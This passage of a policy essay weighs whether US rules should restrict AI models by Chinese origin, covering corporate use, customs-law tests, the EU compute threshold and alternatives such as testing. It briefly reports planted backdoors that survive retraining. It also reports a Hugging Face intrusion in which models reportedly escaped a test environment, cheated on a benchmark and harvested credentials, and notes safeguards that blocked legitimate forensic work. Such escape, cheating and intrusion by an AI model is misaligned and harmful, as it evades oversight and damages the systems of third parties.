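Airbnb has been less specific. Its chief executive, Brian Chesky, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service agent used 13 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba (Fortune, 2025). The House committees wrote to Airbnb in April 2026. Chesky replied that Airbnb was not Alibaba's customer, gave Chinese companies no data, and mainly used a variety of open-source models, some of them American (Lung, *Airbnb's Chesky says US 'misunderstanding' use of Chinese open-source AI models*).

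That agrees with what the committees found about data and payments. It is harder to reconcile with the many exchanges that Qwen helps the company's assistant handle. But if 13 models share the work, Qwen could do one step in many exchanges while American models do most of the computing. Bot Mutiny describes the Qwen model that summarises support cases as fine-tuned, though it is unclear how much training Airbnb added.

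DoorDash has not described any retraining in its best-known use of a Chinese model. According to ComplexDiscovery, co-founder Andy Fang wrote on 6 July 2026 that the company's code reviewer sends simpler work to Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. DoorDash's research group said the same day that this pairing performed better and cost less than the Claude models the company was then using. A DoorDash engineering post still describes the all-Claude version as the production reviewer, so it probably predates the change. Sending tasks to a model does not alter its weights, so DoorDash's copy of Kimi is as Chinese as the one Moonshot published. According to IANS, DoorDash also told investigators that it could switch away from most of its Chinese models almost immediately.

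### One product under different tests

Lone Star 1, the imaginary model that a Texan company made by fine-tuning Qwen, is a harder case. Suppose the company runs it on servers in Virginia and sells a federal agency access to it as an assistant. The table shows how the main tests would classify it, and what would change if the company had started from DeepSeek's weights instead. The last column covers Kimi K3, which an American cloud company hosts for the agency.

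| Test | Lone Star 1, made from Qwen | Lone Star 1, made from DeepSeek | Kimi K3 on American servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's seat | American | American | Chinese |
| Control of the developer | American | American | Chinese |
| Base model | Chinese | Chinese | Chinese |
| Teacher model | None | None | Partly American, if the accusations are right |
| Place of hosting | American | American | American |
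| DHS order on DeepSeek | Not covered | Probably covered | Not covered |
| GSA's final clause | Applies; classification unclear | Applies; classification unclear | Applies; probably foreign |

The DHS order names only one developer, DeepSeek. It therefore probably excludes an American company's product made from a DeepSeek model, but it does not exclude Kimi K3, which a Chinese company developed.

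The GSA clause applies to all three products because the agency would be giving government data to a language model. The clause's exception for open models concerns subcontractors, so it would not help Lone Star 1, which the contractor made itself. It is still unclear whether Qwen's origin counts as Lone Star 1's origin.

GSA's March draft was stricter on this point. Besides requiring American development, it banned AI components that non-US entities had manufactured, developed or controlled, and it would be hard to argue that Qwen isn't one. Contractors objected in the Coalition for Government Procurement's *Comments on proposed AI Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* that they often can't verify where an open-source model was developed. They suggested a test based on who controls the model and where its weights run. Lone Star 1 would pass this test, and Kimi K3 might too if "control" means control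 of the agency's copy rather than of the company that trained the model.

The House chairmen's stated concern is narrower than a base-model test. Their letter in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026) refers to models "developed by entities subject to PRC jurisdiction". Read strictly, that phrase covers Kimi K3 but not Lone Star 1 or Composer 2, whose developers are American. Yet the committees also investigated Anysphere, which developed Composer 2.

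Moonshot has been accused of training Kimi K3 on answers from Claude, an American model, but none of these rules would treat K3 as less foreign for that reason. This is reasonable if the accusations are true, because Moonshot would have taken the answers against Anthropic's terms, and Anthropic has no say in what K3 does. But a regulator who ignores K3's training on Claude needs a reason to count Inkling's training on text from Kimi, a Chinese model. The most plausible reason is that the text could have passed on unwanted restrictions, and Thinking Machines could test Inkling for those directly.

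### If any Chinese ancestor counts

Congress could decide that a model never stops being foreign. The chairmen's foreword to the House Homeland Security Committee report supports this view by describing renamed models as carrying "the original model's training and behavior" into other products. That description is too strong as a general claim, because Perplexity's retraining of R1 showed that at least some of the original behaviour can change.

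A rule like this would also need to define "ancestor." The text-processing part of Kimi follows DeepSeek's design, according to SemiAnalysis, and the configuration file for a later Kimi coding model with the same architecture as K2.5 names DeepSeek V3. DHS's phrase "developed using DeepSeek implementations" might, if read literally, cover Kimi K2.5 and therefore Composer 2. DHS probably did not intend that, since neither model is known to contain DeepSeek's weights. The European project that accepts only European or Canadian weights avoids this problem by exempting published designs.

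Models can also help build other models without passing on any weights. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 with Cursor, a coding company it has acquired, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In its post about Grok 4.5, Cursor says it used its previous model to speed up work on the next one. If that model was a version of Composer, a descendant of Kimi helped develop Grok. An order against Moonshot with the same wording as the DeepSeek order could arguably cover Grok 4.5, even if Grok contains none of Kimi's weights.

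### The test from customs law

American customs law has long treated a product made from foreign materials as coming from the last country where someone *substantially transformed* it, which means turning it into an article with a new name, character or use. The same test matters for federal purchasing because the Trade Agreements Act of 1979 generally bars agencies from making larger purchases of products from China.

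Two court decisions show how much change the test can require. In 1982 the Court of International Trade held that attaching soles in the United States did not transform leather shoe uppers imported from Indonesia, because the uppers were already the essence of the shoe. In 2016 the same court considered a flashlight that Energizer assembled in Vermont from about 50 parts, nearly all of them Chinese. It held that assembly had not transformed the parts, each of which already had a set purpose.

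Composer 2 is a close case under this test. It has a new name, but a name alone counts for little. Its use is narrower, since Kimi is a general-purpose model and Anysphere offers Composer only for coding inside Cursor. Whether its character changed depends partly on the benchmark used, because Anysphere's own benchmark shows a large improvement while the public software test may show almost none. The company could argue that a general-purpose model, unlike a flashlight part, has no set purpose. The government could reply that Kimi is still the essential part of the product, as the leather upper was of the shoe, and that Anysphere's changes were like attaching the sole.

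Lone Star 1 would probably fail, because the Texan company has adjusted Qwen only slightly and the resulting chat assistant does much the same job. DoorDash's Kimi would certainly fail, because nobody has transformed it.

A different approach would follow rulings on ordinary software, in which American customs officials have generally placed importance on where a developer compiles source code into a working program. The closest equivalent for a model may be training, which turns data into weights. But training can use chips in many places. Anysphere's production training job used graphics chips in three regions, and the clusters that generated practice runs were in the United States and Europe.

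The result might even depend on whether the company sells access to the model or a copy of its weights. Federal purchasing rules have traditionally treated a service as coming from the country where its provider is established. If Lone Star 1's maker sold access, the service would be American whether or not the model had been transformed. If it sold the weights, the agency might have to ask whether the product was Chinese.

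Congress used a stricter test for Huawei. Section 889 of the 2019 defence act bars agencies from buying systems that use the company's equipment as a substantial or essential component. An American product with such a component is still banned, however much work the American company did. Under this test, a base model would nearly always be essential to anything made from it, so both Composer 2 and Lone Star 1 would remain Chinese. This makes sense for a security rule if the danger is in the component. Customs law developed mainly for tariffs and labels, where it matters less whether a defect survives manufacturing.

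### The European one-third threshold

Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The company then takes on a provider's duties for its modification. The threshold determines who is responsible for a model but does not assign the model a nationality.

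A common formula gives the approximate amount of computing needed to train a language model:

computing = 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, training takes about two calculations per parameter, or weight, to process the text and four more to work out how to adjust it. Kimi K2.5 has more than a trillion weights but uses only 32 billion for any one token, so those are the ones to count. If its original training used 15 trillion tokens, the calculation is:

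6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10<sup>24</sup>

Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens would take:

6 × 32 billion × 10 billion ≈ 1.9 × 10<sup>21</sup>

That is about 0.07 percent of the original. To pass the one-third threshold, a company would have to train the model on 5 trillion tokens, 500 times as many. Ordinary fine-tuning, including almost anything Lone Star 1's maker is likely to do, falls far below that threshold.

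However, the answer depends on what counts as the original training. Moonshot first trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. SemiAnalysis notes that Moonshot then trained K2 on about 15 trillion more to make Kimi K2.5. Counting both rounds doubles the original computing to about 5.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, and a modifier would need about 10 trillion tokens to pass the threshold.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidelines instead set the threshold for an ordinary general-purpose model at a third of 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. Training a model the size of Kimi K2.5 on only about 174 billion tokens would reach that. Two companies could therefore do the same work on the same model, and only the one that couldn't estimate the original computing would become a provider.

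If Cursor's figures are right, Composer easily passes the main test. When a quarter of the computing came from the base model, the modification used 300 percent as much computing as the original. For Composer 2.5, the figure is about 570 percent. That would bring Composer 2.5's total to almost 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, including both rounds of Kimi's training. This is well above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU's stricter rules begin, although Kimi K2.5 itself appears to be below that level. The estimate is rough because Cursor may count computing differently, especially for reinforcement learning.

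### Why effort is a poor measure of what remains

A company could train a model extensively without changing its political behaviour, or change that behaviour with very little training. Perplexity, for example, retrained R1 on 40,000 prompts. If each example contained 2,000 tokens and Perplexity trained on each once, it used 80 million tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model.

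| Modification | Added computing, relative to the original | Over one-third? | Effect on political restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 10 billion tokens | 0.07% | No | Depends on the data |
| Perplexity's retraining of R1 | About 0.0005% | No | Removed the usual refusals in one large test |
| Composer 2 | About 300% | Yes | Unknown |
| Composer 2.5 | About 570% | Yes | Unknown |

On these assumptions, Perplexity's project was about 60,000 times too small to pass the European threshold, yet it greatly reduced R1's censorship. Under a rule that used the threshold to decide nationality, the retrained model would still be Chinese, while Composer 2 would be American even though its training in programming may have left Kimi's political restrictions in place. Small amounts of training can also add restrictions, as Naseh and colleagues found with a few stock answers about Taiwan.

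The amount of computing used to modify a model is a poor measure of how much its weights change. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing to generate practice runs, but the resulting adjustments can be small. Anysphere's researchers report that they could compress the changes from each training step of a trillion-weight model to a few gigabytes. Those changes add up over many steps, but two companies could use the same amount of computing and change the original weights by very different amounts.

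A supplier could also pass the threshold on purpose, making a Chinese model legally American by training it on harmless text unrelated to the government's concerns. Training on 5 trillion tokens would take about 9.6 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations. If a chip did 400 trillion useful calculations a second and cost $2 an hour to rent, the bill would be about $1.3 million, which would be modest compared with a large federal contract.

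The European threshold makes more sense for its actual purpose. It is reasonable to expect Anysphere to document its work and answer for the result once it has done most of the training, because Moonshot can't explain changes it did not make. A customer would still need to know what Composer 2 refuses to do and how securely it writes code.

No single cut-off would suit all the concerns about foreign models. Retraining doesn't change where users' data goes, which depends on who runs the servers. An agency can test the finished product for censorship and ordinary security flaws, and a good result should count for more than the number of tokens used in retraining.

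Whether a company depends on a Chinese developer has more to do with what it can do next. Anysphere used the same version of Kimi for both Composer 2 and Composer 2.5, so it could improve its product without a new release from Moonshot. Cursor says it is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI. If they succeed, Anysphere will no longer need Chinese weights for its best model. For now, it still sells Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi.

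A deliberate backdoor is the hardest problem because further training may not remove it, as Anthropic's experiments with planted backdoors showed. Lung reports that Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, argued in May 2026 that the origin of open-source AI should matter less because a community of users would notice if something was wrong. His argument is fair for visible faults such as R1's refusals, which outsiders found quickly, but much less convincing for hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. An electricity company that rejects Kimi because it fears a backdoor would have little reason to accept Composer, whatever share of the computing was American.

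## Would restricting models by origin reduce the harms it is aimed at?

A rule restricting models by origin reduces a harm only if it stops people from using a model that would have caused it and what they use instead is safer. The rule is most likely to work in power grids and weapons programmes, where a hidden flaw could be catastrophic and the operator will obey the law. It is very unlikely to stop criminals, who can ignore it and download the restricted model's weights.

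### The case for a simple rule

In CNAS's *Red Lines* (2026), Daniel Remler, a former State Department adviser, makes the fullest case for treating Chinese models as a group. He accepts that any capable model without good safeguards carries some of the same risks, but he thinks the most serious ones come from a ruling party that tolerates no independent centres of power and uses AI as a tool of statecraft. On this view, a model's good behaviour so far is weak evidence that later versions will be safe, because the party can order the developer to change them.

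The US government has restricted software by origin before. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler notes that the Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's antivirus software in 2024 because Russian law compels companies to help the intelligence services. The ban did not depend on how well the software worked.

The House committees add that the Chinese military wants these models. IANS reports that a July 2026 tender for an army cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and that another military project called for models from four Chinese developers on a network disconnected from the internet. This is weaker evidence about the developers than it may seem, because an army can download DeepSeek's weights without the company's help, as Airbnb downloaded Alibaba's.

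Supporters also argue that customers can't protect themselves by testing, since a model with a hidden trigger can pass the leading safety benchmarks, as War on the Rocks explains. That is true, and no current test solves the problem. The article also reports that by April 2025 the security company Protect AI had found more than 352,000 suspicious files in 51,700 models on Hugging Face, but this figure is about a different problem. It covers the whole site, where a stranger can upload a tampered copy of a model from any country.

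The government also can't rely on companies to be careful. Bot Mutiny quotes Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who expects them to ignore security to reduce upfront costs. His expectation is reasonable when other people bear the harm. For example, a company that sells a coding tool keeps the savings from using a cheap model, while its customers have to deal with any flaws in the code.

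An origin rule is also easy to apply, because an official can look up a developer's headquarters in minutes. By contrast, Remler saw CAISI test DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release and then saw the results go unpublished for months.

A crude rule can make sense when its mistakes are cheap. Suppose an organisation would save $400,000 a year by choosing a Chinese model over an American one. If the organisation is a power company that could lose $10 billion to sabotage, excluding the Chinese model pays off if it lowers the yearly chance of sabotage by more than 1 in 25,000:

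$400,000 / $10 billion = 0.00004

For a travel company that could lose $2 million, the exclusion would have to lower the chance of that loss by 20 percentage points. Nobody knows the real probabilities, but a reduction that large is hard to believe, unlike the first threshold.

The rule takes much more work to apply when a product doesn't carry the original developer's name. For example, an official who looked up Composer 2 would have found only an American company.

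### Huawei, Kaspersky and drones

Besides Huawei and ZTE, the House chairmen point to the Chinese company DJI. Police departments, farmers and power companies came to rely on its cheap drones. The House Homeland Security Committee report argues that in both cases Washington acted years after the first warnings.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) did not put Huawei and ZTE on its list of unacceptable security risks until March 2021, nine years after the congressional warning. Removing their telecoms equipment was expensive. Congress set aside $1.9 billion for replacements in 2020, found that this was far too little, and added about $3.1 billion in December 2024. Carriers had to locate and replace each piece of equipment while keeping their networks running.

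Kaspersky was a simpler case, because a customer could generally replace one antivirus program with another.

The drone rule is the broadest of the three. According to the FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025), it covers drones and critical drone parts made in any foreign country, regardless of which company makes them, unless the Pentagon or the Department of Homeland Security clears them. The FCC refuses to approve new drone models covered by the rule but did not ground drones already in use. A similar rule for AI would exclude new models from France's Mistral as well as from Alibaba, which is more than the House committees want.

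The drone rule also had two purposes. Officials worried that foreign drones could spy on Americans or that someone abroad could disable them through a software update, but they also wanted American factories that could supply the country in wartime. The second purpose justifies excluding even a safe drone. A rule on AI models could have the same mixture of motives, in which case passing a good security test would not be enough for a foreign model to be allowed.

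The comparison of AI models with drones and antivirus software is weakest on how much control the maker keeps. Drones and antivirus software receive updates from their makers, which a foreign government could use to gain access and the US government can block. Downloaded weights need no updates, so a US ban on them would be less effective than the ban on Kaspersky, but the Chinese government would also have less power over a company using a downloaded Chinese model, such as Airbnb, than over a drone owner.

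Replacing a model is probably also cheaper than replacing a cell tower's equipment. DoorDash's hardest replacement would take up to six months. If six engineers worked on it full time at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $900,000. It would take more than 5,500 such projects to reach the $5 billion Congress spent on telecoms. That is possible if many companies build Chinese models deep into their products, but DoorDash could replace most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

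A company that saved $400,000 a year by using a Chinese model would recover a $900,000 switching cost in two years and three months. After that, it would be better off than if it had never used the model, even if the government forced it to switch. The argument for acting early therefore has to rest mainly on harm to other people or the loss of American developers, and much less on the company's own switching costs.

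Beijing could still withhold future versions. Jason Hsu of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, thinks China was always going to stop sharing its best models eventually, but he calls an American ban a mistake. A ban would cut American companies off from the models now to protect them from losing access later.

### Who would actually stop using the models?

The most common practical objection is that nobody can stop downloads. Tom's Hardware makes this point about Kimi K3, and Remler, who considers Chinese models a serious threat, agrees that a ban cannot remove weights already on a private server.

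Supporters can reply that a rule doesn't have to reach every copy of a model to reduce harm. Cloud providers and large companies have lawyers and would mostly comply, so smaller companies would have fewer convenient places to rent a Chinese model. That may be enough to address some harms but not others.

Restricting models by origin would do very little against attackers. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that he worries mainly about authoritarian governments gaining more powerful AI than the United States has, and secondly about people using models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. He argues that a ban on use by American businesses addresses neither concern, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

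Amodei is right about attacks, but his argument doesn't cover harms to law-abiding companies and their customers, such as a Chinese model writing insecure code or giving slanted answers about Taiwan. A ban could reduce these harms because the companies it is meant to protect would obey it.

Users who had to switch models would benefit only if the replacement were better. An American model would probably give less slanted answers about China, but it could be more or less secure. For example, a company that replaced GLM-5.3 with Inkling would be switching to a model that was much easier to hijack in Reflection's tests.

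### The Hugging Face intrusion

Opponents of a ban often cite the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face. An AI agent broke into part of the company's systems through a malicious dataset, collected login credentials and spread through several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes the company's attempt to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events.

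The log was full of real attack commands, and the commercial models' safeguards blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Using GLM-5.2 on the company's own servers, the staff did in hours what would usually have taken days, without sending the stolen credentials outside the company.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that models from OpenAI, an American company, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a benchmark. A rule restricting foreign models would not have stopped the attack, and it might have denied Hugging Face the model that helped it.

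The Hugging Face episode is a good example of what an origin rule misses, but it is a weaker argument for Chinese models in particular. Hugging Face needed a capable model that it could run itself, and an American open-weight model would have worked if it was good enough and did not refuse the work. Congress could also exempt security research, as it did when it barred DeepSeek from intelligence systems. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, wrote that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

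### Price and adoption

A ban would probably be expensive, because it seems that many companies use Chinese models and that American ones cost more. In July, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in blind tests of front-end coding at roughly 40 percent lower cost, according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). Brookings' *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (2026) puts Chinese models in general at about 90 percent of the capability of American ones, at a lower price. That figure is a loose measure, but a model at that level may be good enough for tasks such as sorting support tickets.

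Adoption is harder to measure. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) cites an estimate that nearly 80 percent of American start-ups build on Chinese models. That is hard to reconcile with a survey by the start-up investor Y Combinator, described by the Atlantic Council, in which only about half of the founders who responded used open-weight models from any country. The estimate would be more believable if it covered only start-ups that already use open models. In that case, about 40 percent of all start-ups would be using Chinese models, and a restriction would still disrupt many companies.

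A ban on Chinese models would also raise costs for companies that don't use them. Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, said that Chinese models put downward pressure on everyone's prices (Forlini, 2026, *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*). The start-ups that wrote to the White House in July called a ban a "tax on intelligence" because their foreign competitors could still use every model on the market.

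The House chairmen reply that the low prices are partly artificial. They report that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and that state investment funds and subsidised computing keep them in business. If so, prices could rise once customers depend on the models. This worry is reasonable for hosted services and future releases, but it applies less to weights that are already public, since any company with the hardware can offer them at a competitive price. But licences can limit that competition. Kimi K3's terms require a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot.

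Remler also argues that Chinese models are displacing American open-source developers. This harms American producers but benefits American customers, as cheap imports usually do. Congress may decide that the country needs its own open-weight developers, but that reason for a restriction would also apply to a safe and honest Chinese model.

### Who wants what, and who would gain

The people calling for restrictions mostly want less than their critics suggest. Cotton asked the Commerce Secretary to extend existing bars on DeepSeek to more Chinese models and to stop contractors across the government from using them. He is especially concerned that large defence contractors write software with Cursor. The House committees would also restrict the models in high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. Under either proposal, Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer guests.

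In an Atlantic Council article, JP Schnapper-Casteras argues that the government should regulate what people do with models, not the code itself. He opposes barring private companies from using Chinese models, but says federal agencies have ample freedom not to buy them. The main disagreement between supporters and critics of origin-based restrictions is about private use, especially by contractors and infrastructure companies.

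David Sacks, an AI investor who still advises the White House, is the most prominent opponent of a wider ban. Axios quotes his accusation that the leading closed developers "want the government to eliminate their open-source competition". An unnamed source told Axios that leading laboratories or their allies had brought the administration ideas for banning open-source models every three to five months. The source did not identify the laboratories, and Amodei says Anthropic has never called for such a ban.

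The industry's main statement is a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Microsoft published on 24 July. The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, keep customers from being locked into one provider and help defenders find flaws. They concede that nobody can control weights after release or easily trace modified versions. They ask policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions" but never mention China, although the administration was then considering a ban on Chinese models.

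None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, according to *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* (Tom's Hardware). OpenAI and Google joined over the following weekend, but Anthropic did not sign. By 3 August, more than 270 organisations had signed, including DoorDash, which uses Chinese models, and CrowdStrike, which had reported that R1 wrote less secure code after politically sensitive prompts.

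Many of these positions match the companies' interests. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, so it gains when more models are in use. Forlini adds that open models could become more important to Nvidia as OpenAI and Anthropic develop their own chips. Replit builds on other companies' models and wants them to be cheap. OpenAI's opposition to a ban is harder to explain, since a ban would remove competitors. Forlini suggests that OpenAI fears government control over which models companies may offer, a month after officials forced Anthropic's best models off the market.

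Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public, so it would gain from weaker Chinese competition. Amodei calls bans protectionist, but the chip controls and action against distillation that he supports would also hold back his Chinese rivals. *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, an article in Just Security, describes this as an indirect way of eliminating them. That may misjudge Amodei's motives, since he has argued for chip controls for years, but the commercial effect would be similar.

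Opponents of a ban who work outside the large companies also have interests at stake. Schnapper-Casteras is general counsel of a venture capital firm that invests in AI, and many of the start-ups that wrote to the White House use open models. Such interests don't make an argument wrong, but they are a reason to give more weight to claims that go against the speaker's interest, such as the signatories' admission that modified weights are hard to trace.

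Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, would put most of the effort into strengthening American AI, including its open models, rather than into restrictions. In his April 2026 testimony to the House Select Committee, Chan (2026) supported export controls on advanced chips but called them partial solutions with drawbacks. He thinks the controls slowed Chinese laboratories but also pushed China to build its own supply chain. Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese companies had 41 percent.

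### Other ways to reduce the same harms

The table gives a rough judgement of how far each measure would reduce each harm if the government applied it to private companies.

| Measure | Data sent to China | Censorship and slant | Ordinary security flaws | Deliberate backdoor | Dependence on China | Criminal misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | A lot | Some | Little | Some | A lot | None |
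| Testing all capable models | None | Some, if tests cover it | A lot | Little | None | Some |
| Disclosing base models | Little | Some | Some | Little | Some | None |
| Conditions on hosting | A lot | Some, if tests cover it | A lot | Little | None | Little |
| List of named companies | Some | Some | Little | Some | Some | None |
| Support for American open models | Some | Some | Depends on the model | Some | A lot | None |

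Testing has the widest support. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The article *Regulate, Don't Ban* proposes making access to the American market conditional on passing them, and notes that China already imposes a similar condition. Testers can examine Kimi K3 without Moonshot's cooperation because its weights are public. The American and British institutes published their first assessment within days.

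The proposed tests differ in what they would catch. *Regulate, Don't Ban* focuses on hacking, biological weapons and loss of human control, so a model that passed could still refuse to discuss Tiananmen. Remler would also measure hijacking, political alignment and backdoors. He describes all of these as measurable, which is too optimistic about backdoors. He also expects no Chinese model to come close to passing, although GLM-5.2 had withstood every public hijacking attack that CAISI tried.

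A test is fairer than an origin rule because it assesses the model itself, but it is no easier to enforce. If Kimi K3 failed, the government would still have the problem of copies on private servers. Testing would work best where someone already checks what an organisation buys. Remler suggests that government standards could start as voluntary guidance and later become contract terms, as the rules for protecting sensitive defence information did. He estimates that regular testing by CAISI would cost $60 million a year, about 1 percent of what Congress spent on replacing telecoms equipment.

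Disclosing base models would let buyers know what to test and what they might have to replace, but it would not make any model safer. Remler thinks a label that only identifies a Chinese model would be meaningless without public test results. That is slightly overstated, since a defence contractor could use the label to follow an existing rule. But a customer choosing a help desk would learn little from "built on Qwen".

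**Conditions on hosting** could require cloud companies that rent out Chinese models to test each model, isolate it from outside networks and tell customers about known weaknesses. Much of this now falls to customers. Remler says Microsoft is the only major provider to have publicly claimed that it tested a particular Chinese model, DeepSeek's R1, and that Microsoft's documentation now leaves the evaluation of such models to the customer.

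The executive order on hosting that the White House dropped would have required a guarantee of security. This could have worked as a ban, because no provider can guarantee that a model has no hidden flaw. A requirement to test and report would be easier to meet. Neither requirement would apply to a company that runs a model only for itself.

**A list of named companies** lets the government act on evidence about one developer, such as its links to the army or its handling of data, without treating every Chinese start-up the same. But customers can switch to an unlisted company subject to the same Chinese laws, as they can under the DeepSeek order. Listing a company also does little to reduce its income when most of its American users have downloaded its models for free.

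The House committees, Cotton, Chan and the industry letter share one proposal, which is to support American open-weight models. This would give companies a reason to stop using Chinese models without forcing them to. Chan suggests financial incentives for American laboratories, which earn more by selling access to closed models. The industry letter asks for computing, shared datasets and testing tools. Nvidia and American open-weight developers would profit directly from this support.

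The programme would have to produce models companies want to use. American open-weight models still trailed several Chinese ones in the ranking the House committees reviewed, and Airbnb would not switch from Qwen to a subsidised model that performs worse. If the programme succeeded, criminals could download a powerful American model as easily as a Chinese one, and its developer could not recall it either.
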